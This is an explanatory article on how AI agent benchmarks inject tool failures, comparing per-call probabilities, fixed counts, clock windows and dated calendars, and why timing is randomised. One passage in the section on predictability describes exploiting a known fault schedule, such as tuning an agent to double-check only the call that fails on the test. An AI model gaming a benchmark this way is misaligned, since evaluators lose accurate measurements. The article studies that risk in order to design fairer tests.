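# Injected failures in AI agent benchmarks: random timing, fixed frequency and fair comparison

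## What is an injected failure, and what does a benchmark hold fixed?

Fault injection means breaking part of a computer system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Engineers have tested hardware and software this way for decades. In about 2025, researchers began to do the same to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. These benchmarks give the agent an ordinary task, such as changing a customer's order, and introduce failures while it works, such as a search that times out or a record that comes back half complete. Many of them choose the timing of the failures at random and keep the frequency fixed, so that every model tested seems to face equally hard conditions.

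A *fault* is any disturbance that the benchmark injects on purpose. A fault is different from a task failure, because an agent can complete its task despite a fault or fail when none was injected.

### One task, with and without a fault

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into a *tool-using agent*, developers give it descriptions of some functions, or tools, and connect it to a program that can run them. The model makes a *tool call* by outputting the name of a tool and the inputs to pass to it. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then makes another call or gives a final answer. The sequence of calls and responses in one run is the *trajectory*.

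Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Manchester to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel. A *clean run*, with no faults in it, might take six tool calls:

1. Search for flights.
2. Place a hold on the cheapest one.
3. Search for hotels.
4. Confirm the flight, which charges the user's card.
5. Book the hotel.
6. Fetch the itinerary and check it.

The benchmark then checks the booking records. If they show one confirmed flight and one hotel room in the right name, the agent passes.

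Now suppose the fourth call in the same task times out. The agent searches, holds a flight and finds a hotel as before, but when it asks to confirm the flight, it receives only a message that the request timed out. Nothing in the trajectory so far shows whether the airline took the booking. Xu (2026) explains in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that a retry may carry out the action twice, while an agent that assumes success may leave the user without a ticket. Stopping is no better, since nobody then knows whether the flight was booked. A careful agent would fetch the itinerary and confirm again only if the flight is missing from it, which takes one or two extra calls. A hastier agent would repeat the confirmation at once and might buy two tickets.

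If the first confirmation never reached the airline, the hasty agent ends up with the same correct booking as the careful one. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove about agents, makes the general point that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information along the way. The agent may learn the true state from a later tool call in time to act on it, learn it too late, or never learn it.

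The timeout in the example comes from the *injector*, the software between the agent and its environment that determines when a fault occurs and produces it. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, does this by routing every tool call through its own layer, which records the call and changes the tool's response when a fault is due. An injector that replaces the response with an error message may let the booking go through first, whereas one that blocks the call prevents the booking. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, but retrying immediately is the right move only if the booking did not go through, because otherwise it buys a second ticket.

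The program that runs the model's tool calls is the *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness. Some scaffolds only pass messages back and forth. Others repeat a timed-out call, repair malformed data, or stop a call that looks like a duplicate, and the model may never see any sign of the fault. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people usually evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Xu's experiment gives some idea of how much the surrounding software can do without the model's help. Xu recorded a set of model responses and replayed them identically through several versions of the software. When the response to an action was lost or arrived late, simpler software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A fuller version, which kept a ledger of its actions and gave each one a stable identity that the target system could recognise,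 repeated none. Those trials ran against a small test database, so the results are weak evidence about airline systems.

### Where the method comes from

Fault injection developed in dependability engineering, which deals with computers that must keep working when parts of them break. These computers contain mechanisms that act only when something goes wrong. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) wrote that faults are the proper inputs for testing these mechanisms, and that injection supplies them faster than they would occur naturally. They described a test by four sets: the faults, the work the system performs during the test, the readouts testers collect, and the measures testers compute from those readouts. An agent benchmark has the same parts, with tasks as the work, trajectories as the readouts and scores as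 the measures. Arlat and colleagues also recommended randomly sampling both the faults and the work from what the system would meet in operation, to keep bias in the estimates low.

The early tools injected faults physically. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes probes that forced current onto the pins of a chip, and a Swedish system that placed a small computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one of its two processors to heavy-ion radiation. Software tools did similar work more cheaply by corrupting memory or registers, either when a timer ran out or when the program reached a chosen instruction. The timer was the simplest trigger, but its effects were hard to predict because it fired regardless of what the program was doing. One of these tools, Ftape, became the basis of a benchmark that measured how often a computer failed under faults and how much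 performance it lost, which makes it a fairly close predecessor of today's agent benchmarks. The paper also notes that injection cannot measure how long a system will run between failures in real use, because the tester chooses how often faults occur, and this limit applies to agent benchmarks too.

Netflix popularised the idea outside that field. It wanted its services to survive the failure of a virtual machine, which is the most common kind of failure in a public cloud, according to an article in ACM Queue. So its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly picks machines serving real customers and shuts them down. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, to be sure you could repair it on a motorway in the rain. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chaos Monkey ran only in working hours,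 when engineers were on hand to respond.

They also turned the practice into an experimental method. The engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of videos customers start per second. They split a small share of users into two groups and make a service fail for one of them, such as the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If both groups still start videos at about the same rate, the engineers gain confidence in the system; otherwise, they have found something to repair.

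*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied the approach to language-model agents, crediting Netflix for it, and several similar benchmarks followed in 2026. The purpose had shifted somewhat. Netflix compared a system with itself, with and without the fault, so it didn't need to make faults equal across different systems. A benchmark that compares several models does need to, because if one model gets three timeouts and another gets none, the difference in their scores may have little to do with the models.

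### What a benchmark holds fixed

The field has no settled name for the quantity of faults that a benchmark is meant to hold fixed across the models it compares. Dependability engineers use the term "faultload", which in *EDFI* (Giuffrida, Kuijsten and Tanenbaum, 2013) covers the types and locations of the faults. *Adversity budget* is a descriptive term for the fixed quantity, not an established one in the literature. The quantity can be a probability per call, a count per run or a total intensity, and these differ more than their names suggest.

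When a benchmark sets a fault probability per call, the injector in effect tosses a weighted coin at each tool call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses probabilities from 0 to 0.5 and applies them at each eligible step, meaning each call at which the benchmark permits a fault. If the probability is *p*, a run has *n* eligible calls, and the tosses are independent, then the run contains *np* faults on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the trip example, with six calls and *p* = 1/6, the average is one fault per run, but about 33 percent of runs contain no fault, about 40 percent contain exactly one, and about 26 percent contain two or more. Longer tasks contain more faults on average and, as the same paper points out, are more likely to contain at least one, because the probability applies at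 each step.

A benchmark that sets a count per run fixes the number of faults and leaves only their position to chance. *SSCBench* describes a typical test as one intervention at one eligible tool call, after which the tester records the trajectory and scores the outcome. For the trip, this might mean exactly one timeout, equally likely at any of the six calls. If the agent makes twelve calls instead, it still gets one timeout, so the rate per call is halved.

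A total intensity takes account of the fact that some faults are worse than others. The benchmark gives each kind of fault a weight and holds the weighted sum fixed:

$$I = \sum_i w_i n_i$$

where *nᵢ* is the number of faults of kind *i* in the run and *wᵢ* is the weight of that kind. If a timeout that clears on the next attempt has weight 1 and a booking service that stays down has weight 3, then a budget of 3 buys three timeouts or one outage. There is a reason to want something like this. When *AgentCheck* put five agent configurations through ten tests for each of twelve fault types, the average number of passes ran from 4.2 for the hardest type to a full 10 for the easiest. The weights, however, are the designer's judgement, and a different designer could defend different ones. Gupta uses a weighted sum of this form, though for changes to the wording of the task and not for tool faults.

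Gupta and the paper on self-healing orchestrators both use "intensity" for a setting that governs the probability of a fault at each call, not for a weighted total. The phrase "same frequency" can describe any of these budgets. "One fault per six calls" could reasonably mean a probability of 1/6 at every call, or one fault in every six-call task. The table shows how the budgets for the trip differ once an agent needs twelve calls instead of six.

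| Quantity held fixed | Setting | Run of six calls | Run of twelve calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per call | 1/6 | One fault on average; none in 33% of runs | Two faults on average; none in 11% of runs |
| Count per run | 1 | Exactly one fault | Exactly one fault |
| Total intensity | 3 | Three timeouts or one outage | Three timeouts or one outage |

Agents differ in how many calls they make on the same task, so one setting can give different models different numbers of faults.

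It therefore helps to distinguish the *nominal rate*, which is the fault probability in the benchmark's configuration, from *exposure*, which is the set of faults that reached the agent in a run. A run in which no faults reached the agent is a zero-exposure run. The same gap appeared in older fault-injection work. Giuffrida and colleagues cite earlier campaigns in which as many as 40 percent of the experiments activated no fault, usually because the program never executed the faulty code. They built their tool so that the running system meets the distribution of faults that the tester specifies, and they argued that results are difficult to compare across systems without such a guarantee.

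A budget leaves open when faults occur in a run. The *schedule* specifies this, along with the kind of each fault. It can be a rule, such as "toss the coin before every call", or a concrete list, such as "timeout at call four". If a schedule involves chance, the computer generates it from a *seed*, a number that fixes a pseudo-random sequence, so anyone with the seed and the same software can replay the draws. A benchmark can also give every system it compares the same draws, a technique statisticians call *common random numbers*. The aim is for shared luck to cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

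Suppose that two models attempt a few hundred tasks like the trip, under the same budget and with faults at random moments. One model completes 80 percent of them and the other 70 percent. If the tester also has clean runs of the same tasks, they can calculate each model's *retention*, its performance with faults divided by its performance without them. The model with the higher score may be better at recovering from faults. It may also have been better at booking trips to begin with, its timeouts may have happened to fall during hotel searches rather than flight payments, or its scaffold may have retried the call automatically. If two models face the same budget at random times, what does a difference between their scores show?

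## How does a benchmark decide when a failure strikes?

A benchmark that injects failures at "random times" may measure time in the agent's tool calls, seconds of real time, hours in a simulated business, or steps towards finishing the task. Designers also choose how much to leave to chance. Under some schedules a run can finish without a fault, while under others every agent that tries to make a payment meets a timeout. The measure of time also matters when an agent finishes early, since the agent may score well only because its run ended before most of the faults were due.

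### A separate draw at every tool call

The simplest schedule is the weighted coin described earlier, which the injector tosses each time the agent calls a tool:

```
choose p and a seed
for each tool call the agent makes:
    u = next random number between 0 and 1
    if u < p:
        pick a type of fault and inject it
    else:
        run the tool and return its real response
```

Here each tool call has the same fixed probability *p* of failing, so the number of faults and their positions are random. Faults depend on tool calls rather than elapsed time, so none occur while the agent is making no calls. The draws are independent, so a fault at call four does not change the chance of a fault at call five. A retry also gets its own draw, so at *p* = 0.3 it has a 30 percent chance of failing again.

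Gupta uses this kind of schedule in ReliabilityBench. The benchmark has three levels of fault intensity, labelled λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the configuration sets the actual failure rates at 0.075, 0.175 and 0.275. At the light level, the injector produces only brief timeouts, slow responses and empty responses. At the medium level, half the faults are timeouts or temporary refusals because the agent has sent too many requests, and the rest are truncated, outdated or differently formatted data. The heavy level adds suspended accounts and failures that spread from one service to another. Anyone comparing the light and heavy levels is therefore changing both the frequency and the kind of fault.

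Gupta ran only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, so the published results compare clean tools with tools that fail on 17.5 percent of calls. Many of the tasks are short, and in clean runs one of the two agent designs averaged 2.1 calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At a 17.5 percent failure rate, a run of two calls has a 68 percent chance of having no fault, and a run of five calls has a 38 percent chance. The total number of faults also varies. At the same λ, Gupta counted 47 explicit errors for one agent design and 52 for the other.

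The paper's algorithm also answers the question from the booking example of whether a timed-out payment went through. If a retry can clear the fault, the injector returns an error message without running the tool. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the response. A timed-out payment in this benchmark has therefore never gone through, so an immediate retry is safe.

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of schedule to much longer tasks. Agents fill the gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable, so that each item obeys its own rules and the whole plan stays within overall limits. The tools only look things up in stored files, which makes them very reliable, so the benchmark simulates network trouble by rejecting each tool call with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The paper shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the timetable tasks.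 The model's scores fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3.

The same model averaged 156 steps per task in the benchmark's main tests. If each step makes one tool call, a probability of 0.1 means about 16 rejections per task, whereas the six-call booking would have fewer than one on average. Yang, Song and colleagues found that tasks with more gaps to fill were particularly sensitive to the failures. Those tasks also need more calls and so contain more rejections, which may account for some of the difference. (The paper's "decoy budget" is something else. It counts misleading options in the puzzle, not faults.)

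### A fixed number of faults in random positions

With a fixed count of *K* faults per run, the injector picks all the positions in advance:

```
choose K, N and a seed
positions = K different numbers picked at random from 1 to N
for call number 1, 2, 3, ... that the agent makes:
    if the call number is in positions:
        inject a fault
    else:
        run the tool and return its real response
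```

*SSCBench* describes a test with one intervention at one eligible call, which is the case *K* = 1. This schedule also counts tool calls, but unlike independent draws, it requires the injector to place the faults between call 1 and call *N* before anyone knows how many calls the agent will make.

One solution is to take *N* from a clean run, which gives *N* = 6 for the Lisbon booking. An agent that finishes the booking in five calls will then miss the single fault one time in six. An agent that takes twelve calls will always meet the fault, but always in the first half of the run. An agent that stops after *m* calls, where *m* is smaller than *N*, receives *Km*/*N* of the planned faults on average. Raising *N* spreads the faults across longer runs, but more short runs then end before a fault is due. Lowering *N* makes the faults more likely to arrive but crowds them into the opening calls.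 A tester who plans exactly one fault per run therefore still needs to check how many arrived.

Fixing the count also affects whether a retry works. With *K* = 1 and a timeout that affects only one call, an immediate retry always gets through because no more faults are injected in that run. Under independent draws, the retry can also time out.

The list of positions exists before the run starts, so a tester can inspect it or reuse it for another model. OSWorld-Noisy, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, also computes its schedule in advance. Testers can also schedule independent draws in advance by generating enough random numbers and assigning one to each call number.

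### Faults on a clock

Networks often fail for a period of time, regardless of what their users are doing. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imitate this in *DuMateBench* by injecting failures during windows of real time. They reconstructed 200 tasks, many of them office work, from user sessions on a commercial agent platform, and run each in an isolated container with a 30-minute limit.

At the start of a run, the injector switches on three network faults for 8 seconds each. Lookups of web addresses fail, data arrives late or goes missing, and some destinations become unreachable. After that, a background program makes three separate draws every 45 seconds:

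| Network fault | Chance at each draw | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Address lookups fail | 0.35 | 6 seconds |
| Data arrives late or goes missing | 0.45 | 10 seconds |
| Some destinations become unreachable | 0.25 | 8 seconds |

The chance that a given draw starts at least one fault is 1 − (0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75), or about 73 percent. If the selected faults all start at the same moment, the network has at least one active fault for about 6.5 of every 45 seconds on average.

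The benchmark fixes the interval between random draws, the probabilities of failures and their durations, but chance determines which failures occur. The draws continue until the run ends, so slower agents face more of them. Among the 20 combinations of model and agent software that Niu and colleagues tested, the fastest averaged 275 seconds per task and the slowest 1,039 seconds, or roughly 6 and 23 rounds of draws.

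The number of faults that reach the agent can differ from the number of windows. Niu and colleagues exempt traffic between the agent and its language model from faults, so a window has no effect if it opens and closes while the model is composing its next step. The agent could miss even the faults at start-up if the model takes more than 8 seconds to produce its first network request. An agent that sends ten requests during a ten-second window could receive ten errors from a single draw. Reusing a seed can repeat the windows at the same seconds, but it can't fix the timing of the agent's requests, because the model's response time varies from run to run.

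Simulated time removes the effect of response speed. In Shi, Tao and colleagues' *MerchantBench* (2026), an agent runs an online shop for a simulated year and buys each item from a supplier after a customer orders it. The simulator advances in 8,760 hourly steps. At each step, it randomly determines whether a supplier changes a price, withdraws a product or delays shipping. Each product has its own probabilities for these events, which the researchers calibrated to records from a real wholesale platform. Stock shortages arise instead when orders use up a supplier's inventory, so the agent's own sales help to cause them.

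The agent can act only once every 12 steps, so a supplier can fail between two decisions. The simulated market also keeps running when the agent stops working. In one run, an agent using the model Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it took no action in the shop in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. A shop closes early only if it exhausts its security deposit, which covers any fines it cannot pay in cash.

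Shops that last the whole year therefore go through the same number of hourly steps. They can still differ in their exposure to failures, because a supplier's failure directly affects only the shops that sell its products. The average number of products on sale ranged from 19 to 50 across the combinations of model and agent software that Shi and colleagues tested.

### Faults tied to the agent's progress

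A timeout during a hotel search tests something different from a timeout during a payment. Designers who care about a particular moment can attach the fault to an action. In DuMateBench, for example, the first eligible call to the tool that reads text from images always fails. The timing of this fault isn't random, but an agent that never uses the tool won't encounter it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with two others in *DynaWeave*. Their software takes existing tasks in which only the agent's actions change anything and adds outside events, such as another guest taking the last room. They built it to produce training examples, not to rank models. The collection has 2,095 scenarios and 3,414 events, or fewer than two events per scenario on average.

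An event in DynaWeave can have one of three triggers. Under *action completion*, it occurs immediately after the agent finishes a specified tool call. For instance, after the agent checks that a hotel room is free, the simulator gives the room to someone else. The result of the check was correct, but it is out of date by the time the agent tries to book.

Under *virtual time*, the simulator gives each tool call a duration and adds the durations up:

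$$c_{k+1} = c_k + d(a_k)$$

where *c* is the time on the virtual clock and *d*(*aₖ*) is the duration of the agent's *k*th action. The seconds a model spends composing its response do not count. To set the time of an event, the software adds up the durations along a reference solution to the original task and picks a moment when the event can still affect later decisions. During the run, the event occurs at the first break between actions after the clock reaches that time, provided that its other conditions hold. An agent that takes a different route through the task may be at a different stage when this happens.

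Under *random activation*, an event that meets its conditions occurs with a set probability at each break between actions, and a fixed seed makes the draws repeatable. Each event can happen only once, so it is more likely to occur at an early break than a late one. With a probability of 0.2, for example, the event has a 20 percent chance of occurring at the first eligible break and an 8 percent chance of occurring at the fifth. The chance that it doesn't occur at any of the first five is 33 percent.

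With any of these triggers, the agent may finish before the event occurs. Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the success criteria only for events that took place. Suppose an event moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00. The checker requires a booking at 16:00 if the event occurs, or at 15:30, as in the original task, if the agent finishes first. An agent that finishes early is not marked wrong for missing a change it could not have known about, but it has also completed an easier task.

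### One calendar for everyone

A designer can also remove chance from the timing. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 to run up to four online shops over the calendar year 2026. Ten market events and eight promotions fall on the same dates in every run. A storm, for instance, raises demand for food and lowers it for fashion and footwear. Events can also lengthen delivery times. The promotions are more opportunities than faults, but the agent still has to plan around them.

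Every run uses the same seed for the small random draws that remain, such as whether to round a fraction of a sale up or down. According to Fan and colleagues, two runs with the same actions therefore end the year with exactly the same money. The seed does not fix the wording of suppliers' messages, which comes from a language model, or the delivery times in suppliers' catalogues, so both can differ between runs.

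The calendar fixes the date of each event, but not how much an agent does between events. Each tool call uses up some of a 600-minute working day, and the agent can skip to the next morning at any time. A turn in this benchmark is one response from the model, which may contain several tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the year in 432 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Both models faced the same 18 dated events over the year, but Claude averaged one every 24 turns and Gemini one every 146, a sixfold difference in frequency per turn.

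An agent cannot avoid later events by taking fewer turns, because the year still runs until 31 December. However, the benchmark ends a run early after 4,000 turns, three consecutive turns without a tool call, or ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Four of the eighteen models went bankrupt in some of their runs. A business that fails in March does not reach an event in June, so two runs have identical event calendars only until the day the shorter one ends.

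Some disruptions in E-Commerce Bench depend on the agent's actions rather than the date. Each supplier retires after filling a certain number of orders, which the agent cannot see, so an agent that buys repeatedly from one supplier will lose it sooner. Benchmarks often combine scheduled disruptions with other kinds. DuMateBench, for example, has both timed windows and a fault tied to a particular tool.

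### How long a fault lasts

A schedule also has to specify *persistence*, which is how long a fault lasts once it begins. A *transient* fault clears after a while, a *permanent* one lasts until the end of the run, and an *intermittent* one comes and goes. The retired suppliers in E-Commerce Bench are permanent faults, and the recurring network trouble in DuMateBench is intermittent. ToolMaze, one of the benchmarks on which Yang, Liu and colleagues tested their trained models, has both transient and permanent faults. Some return an explicit error message, while others corrupt the output without warning.

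The right response depends on how long the failure lasts. If the airline's payment service is down for a few seconds, the agent should wait and try again, but if it is down for good, the agent should find another airline or tell the user that it cannot complete the booking. The first timeout looks the same in both cases, so the agent can only tell which it is by trying again or checking some other way.

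One draw can lead to many faulty responses. In MerchantBench, a supplier event lasts 168 to 672 simulated hours (one to four weeks), during which the agent has 14 to 56 opportunities to act. A single draw for a shipping delay adds 12 to 96 hours to the supplier's dispatch time throughout that period, so it can make many orders late. A tester might count this as one fault or as dozens, depending on whether they count draws or late orders.

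A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a fault begins with probability *p* at any call while the tools are working, and then affects *L* calls in a row. Between one fault and the next there are (1 − *p*)/*p* working calls on average, so over a long run the share of calls that fail is:

$$\frac{pL}{1 - p + pL}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and faults that last one call, 10 percent of calls fail. If each fault lasts five calls, the share rises to 36 percent with the same *p*. Lowering *p* to about 0.022 would bring the share back to 10 percent, but the failed calls would then come in clusters. A six-call booking that starts with working tools would have an 88 percent chance of meeting no fault, compared with 53 percent for one-call faults. Two benchmarks could therefore have the same failure rate even though one spreads short faults across many runs and the other concentrates longer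 faults in a few.

To produce lasting faults, the injector must keep a record of what is currently broken. The algorithm Gupta prints for ReliabilityBench makes a fresh draw at every call and keeps no such record. Gupta classes a change in data format as a fault that a retry cannot clear, but with this algorithm the next call to the same tool may well return data in the usual format. DuMateBench's logs record when each fault is selected, takes effect and ends, so a tester can distinguish the number of draws from the time the network was impaired.

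The main schedules differ as follows:

| Schedule | Clock | Quantity fixed | Quantity left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at every tool call | Tool calls | Probability per call | Number of faults and their positions |
| Fixed count in random positions | Tool calls | Number of faults planned | Positions, and how many faults arrive in a short run |
| Windows in real time | Seconds | Interval between draws, probabilities and durations | Number of windows, and how many requests fall inside them |
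| Draw at every simulator step | Simulated hours | Probabilities per step | Which suppliers fail, and whether the agent depends on them |
| Trigger on an action | Progress through the task | The action that sets off the fault | Whether the agent takes that action, and when |
| Dated calendar | Simulated days | Events and their dates | Number of turns between events, and whether the run lasts long enough to meet them |

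## Why randomise the timing?

Designers randomise the timing of faults for three reasons, although a fault at the same point in every run is easier to set up and produces less noisy scores. A fault at one fixed moment tests recovery only at that moment, a regular pattern of faults can become predictable, and a fixed schedule ties faults to whatever the agent is doing at the time. All three reasons are sound up to a point, but predictability is a problem for fewer agents than one might expect.

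### One moment tests one kind of recovery

In the Lisbon booking, the hasty agent immediately repeats every call that times out. Suppose each run contains exactly one timeout, and the timed-out call always went through. Repeating a search or fetching the itinerary twice does no harm, and a second hold on the flight expires. But repeating the payment buys a second ticket, and repeating the hotel booking reserves a second room.

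This agent's pass rate depends on when the timeout occurs, even though the agent behaves the same way each time. It passes every run if the timeout always occurs during the flight search, and fails every run if the timeout always occurs during the payment. If the timeout is equally likely at each of the six calls, the agent passes four runs in six, or 67 percent.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, measured how much timing matters for agents that solve scientific problems. They divided 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into 3 to 13 turns each, with later turns relying on the results of earlier ones. The injected faults are misleading information rather than broken tools. For instance, one replaces a technical term with an equivalent, and another removes a condition that the agent needs.

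Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a fault, three times in each condition. A task counted as solved only if the final answer was correct and the reasoning was valid, and only if human assessors and a language model acting as a judge agreed on this. (The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the eight models under test, but it did not know which model had produced the work.)

For seven of their thirteen types of fault, Lyu and colleagues compared early, middle and late positions. The table shows how far the share of solved tasks fell, in percentage points, averaged across the eight models:

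| Fault | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical term changes | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Units or scales change | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| A symbol changes or has two meanings | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| A necessary condition is missing | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| A statement contradicts an earlier step | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| A correlation appears as a cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| A hint suggests an unsuitable method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

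On average, late faults did more damage than early ones for all seven types. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late fault leaves the agent less opportunity to check and correct its work. That can't be the whole explanation, because passing off a correlation as a cause did the most damage in the middle of the run. Some of the averages depend heavily on one model. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 43 points when an unsuitable hint came early and 75 when it came late, while the average loss for the other seven models rose only from 29 to 32.

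When a false citation caused a failure, it appeared at least two turns later in 74 percent of cases, so a benchmark that examined only the agent's next step would miss many of these failures. A changed technical term took effect immediately in 94 percent of cases. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 83 percent lasted until the end of the task.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated the same type of fault up to three times in a task. With contradictory statements, the average loss rose from 59 points for one fault to 74 for two and 76 for three. With unsuitable hints, it rose from 45 to 74 and then fell slightly to 72. When a correlation was presented as a cause, a single fault lowered the score by 88 points, which left little room for further loss. These single-fault losses are larger than those in the study's main experiment, presumably because only some tasks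 have room for three faults of the same type. A schedule that changes both the number of faults and their timing can therefore make the two effects hard to separate.

The best way to recover may also depend on when something goes wrong. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate Android phones, and it uses agents' own errors rather than injected faults. Lim and colleagues collected 312 recorded runs in which an agent made an error, used a language model to locate the first error in each, and restored the phone to its state around that point. They then had a range of agents continue from there and compared two remedies.

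One remedy was to rewind to just before the error and let the agent retry that step. This raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points when the original agent had taken three steps or fewer before its error, but by only 3.4 points when it had taken seven or more. The other remedy left the error in place and carried out one recovery action for the agent. Lim and colleagues measured its value by comparing an action that had led to success in another run with one that had led to failure. The successful action did not help after early errors, when the success rate was 1.0 point lower than with the failed action, but after late errors the rate was 5.9 points higher.

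The advantage of the good action over rewinding grew by 12.2 points between early and late errors (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8). It grew for 17 of the 18 models. Lim and colleagues think that an early mistake takes little work to redo, while an agent with a long history mostly needs the right next action. If injected faults work the same way, a benchmark that injects them only near the start will favour agents that are good at starting again.

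### Can an agent see the fault coming?

An agent can exploit a fixed failure schedule only if someone or something has first learned the schedule. A language model's parameters do not change during a test, and each run normally starts with only the instructions and the task. If the fourth call times out in all of 500 runs, the model is no better able to anticipate the timeout in the last run than in the first, because it has no information from the earlier runs.

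One way an agent can learn the schedule is by noticing that faults recur at regular intervals within a run. In AgentCE-Bench, where one model averaged 156 steps per task, a fault at every tenth call would occur about 15 times in a run. An agent that noticed the pattern could make a throwaway lookup whenever the next fault was due, to protect the calls that mattered. Short tasks offer less opportunity for this, since a single fault in a six-call booking, for example, doesn't form a pattern.

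Some scaffolds also carry notes or reusable procedures from one run to the next, which gives the agent the memory that the model lacks. Developers can also study the failures and adjust the agent's instructions. Some changes, such as telling the agent to check whether a payment went through before repeating it, would help real users too, but telling it to double-check the fourth call would help only on the test. Random timing does not prevent developers from training a model on faults from the same generator.

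Random schedules differ in how unpredictable they are. Suppose there is exactly one fault, equally likely at any of *N* calls. If the agent reaches call *k* without a fault, the chance that call *k* fails is:

$$\frac{1}{N-k+1}$$

For the six-call booking, the chance that the next call fails, if none has failed yet, rises from 17 percent at the first call to 20 percent at the second, 50 percent at the fifth and 100 percent at the sixth. After the fault, the chance falls to zero, so a developer who knew that each run contains exactly one fault could have the agent stop checking its work at that point. Deciding independently at each call whether to inject a fault avoids this problem. The agent can still learn that faults are common, but not which call will fail next.

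*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) offers both regular and random schedules. It tests whether web agents can reuse procedures learned on an earlier version of a site. One of its faults is a full-screen pop-up that blocks every click until the agent dismisses it. Under the *once* schedule, the pop-up does not return after the agent dismisses it. Under *multiple*, it returns every time the agent moves to another page. Under *random*, each page load has a random chance of triggering the pop-up, which then appears after a random delay so that the agent cannot anticipate it.

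By that reasoning, the random schedule is a bigger improvement over *multiple* than over *once*. Under *multiple*, an agent that has dismissed pop-ups on three successive pages has good reason to expect a fourth. Under *once*, it has no reason to expect the pop-up, because the agents in this comparison had learned their procedures on sites without pop-ups and could not add to them during the test.

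Chen and colleagues used the three schedules to compare two methods on Magento, a system for running online shops. The first, ASI, saves successful procedures as short programs that the agent can call later. The second, MPCR, uses the same saved programs but checks which actions are possible on the current page before choosing one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed, on the version of the site where the agent learned its procedures and on a newer one:

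| Schedule | Site version | MPCR | ASI | MPCR's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Original | 30.7 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| Once | Newer | 18.4 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Multiple | Original | 20.4 | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Multiple | Newer | 8.8 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Random | Original | 31.0 | 27.0 | 4.0 |
| Random | Newer | 20.2 | 18.2 | 2.0 |

MPCR came first in all six comparisons, so the ranking of the two methods did not depend on the schedule. On the original site, however, its lead shrank from 13.7 points under *once* to 4.0 under *random* and 2.4 under *multiple*.

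We cannot attribute that change to random timing, because the number of pop-ups changed as well. Chen and colleagues note that the random schedule sometimes produced no pop-up, and they consider it the mildest of the three. Several of the leads are also small compared with the noise. When Chen and colleagues repeated the *once* and no-pop-up tests on Magento, success rates had standard deviations of up to 2.3 points. On the original site, ASI did slightly better under *multiple* than under *once*, although a pop-up on every page can hardly be easier to handle than a single one. To isolate the effect of timing, a tester would need to keep exactly one pop-up in every run and change only when it appears.

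### Separating the time from the task

In the Lisbon booking, a timeout at the fourth call is always a timeout during payment. If a model handles it badly, the tester can't tell whether the model has trouble with payments or with interruptions halfway through a task. DuMateBench has a similar problem because its injector always switches on the same three network faults at the start of each run, so an agent always takes its first actions on a faulty network.

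Regular intervals can cause the same confusion. Suppose an agent copies records from one system to another one at a time, so its odd-numbered calls are reads and its even-numbered calls are writes. If every tenth call fails, every failure hits a write, and the benchmark never tests recovery from a failed read. Deciding at random whether each call fails would spread the failures over both.

Random timing also keeps the moment of a fault from depending on how well the run is going. This isn't true of AndroidFlux, where the agents made the errors themselves. A late error there may come from a harder part of the task, or from a task that was harder throughout. Lim and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing the tasks into three groups by length, and they found the same pattern in each group. Still, late errors could differ from early ones in other ways. An injector that picks the moment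 at random prevents such systematic differences, at least for agents that are all still running when the fault is due.

Even with random timing, late faults will strike payments more often than early faults do, because an agent has to find a flight before it can pay for one. Lyu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Some of their faults push the agent towards an unjustified conclusion, which makes sense only when the agent is about to reach a conclusion, so they left these faults out when they compared positions. A benchmark can weaken the link between a fault's timing and the type of call it strikes by using tasks in which payments come at different points. It also needs to record which call each fault struck, and when, so that an analyst can compare faults in early payments with faults in late ones.

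### Random timing still favours some moments

Suppose that each run contains one fault, which strikes either early or late. After an early fault, model A completes 90 percent of its tasks and model B completes 60 percent. After a late fault, A completes 50 percent and B completes 70 percent. If *q* is the share of faults that strike early, the two models' overall success rates are:

$$S_A = 0.9q + 0.5(1-q), \qquad S_B = 0.6q + 0.7(1-q)$$

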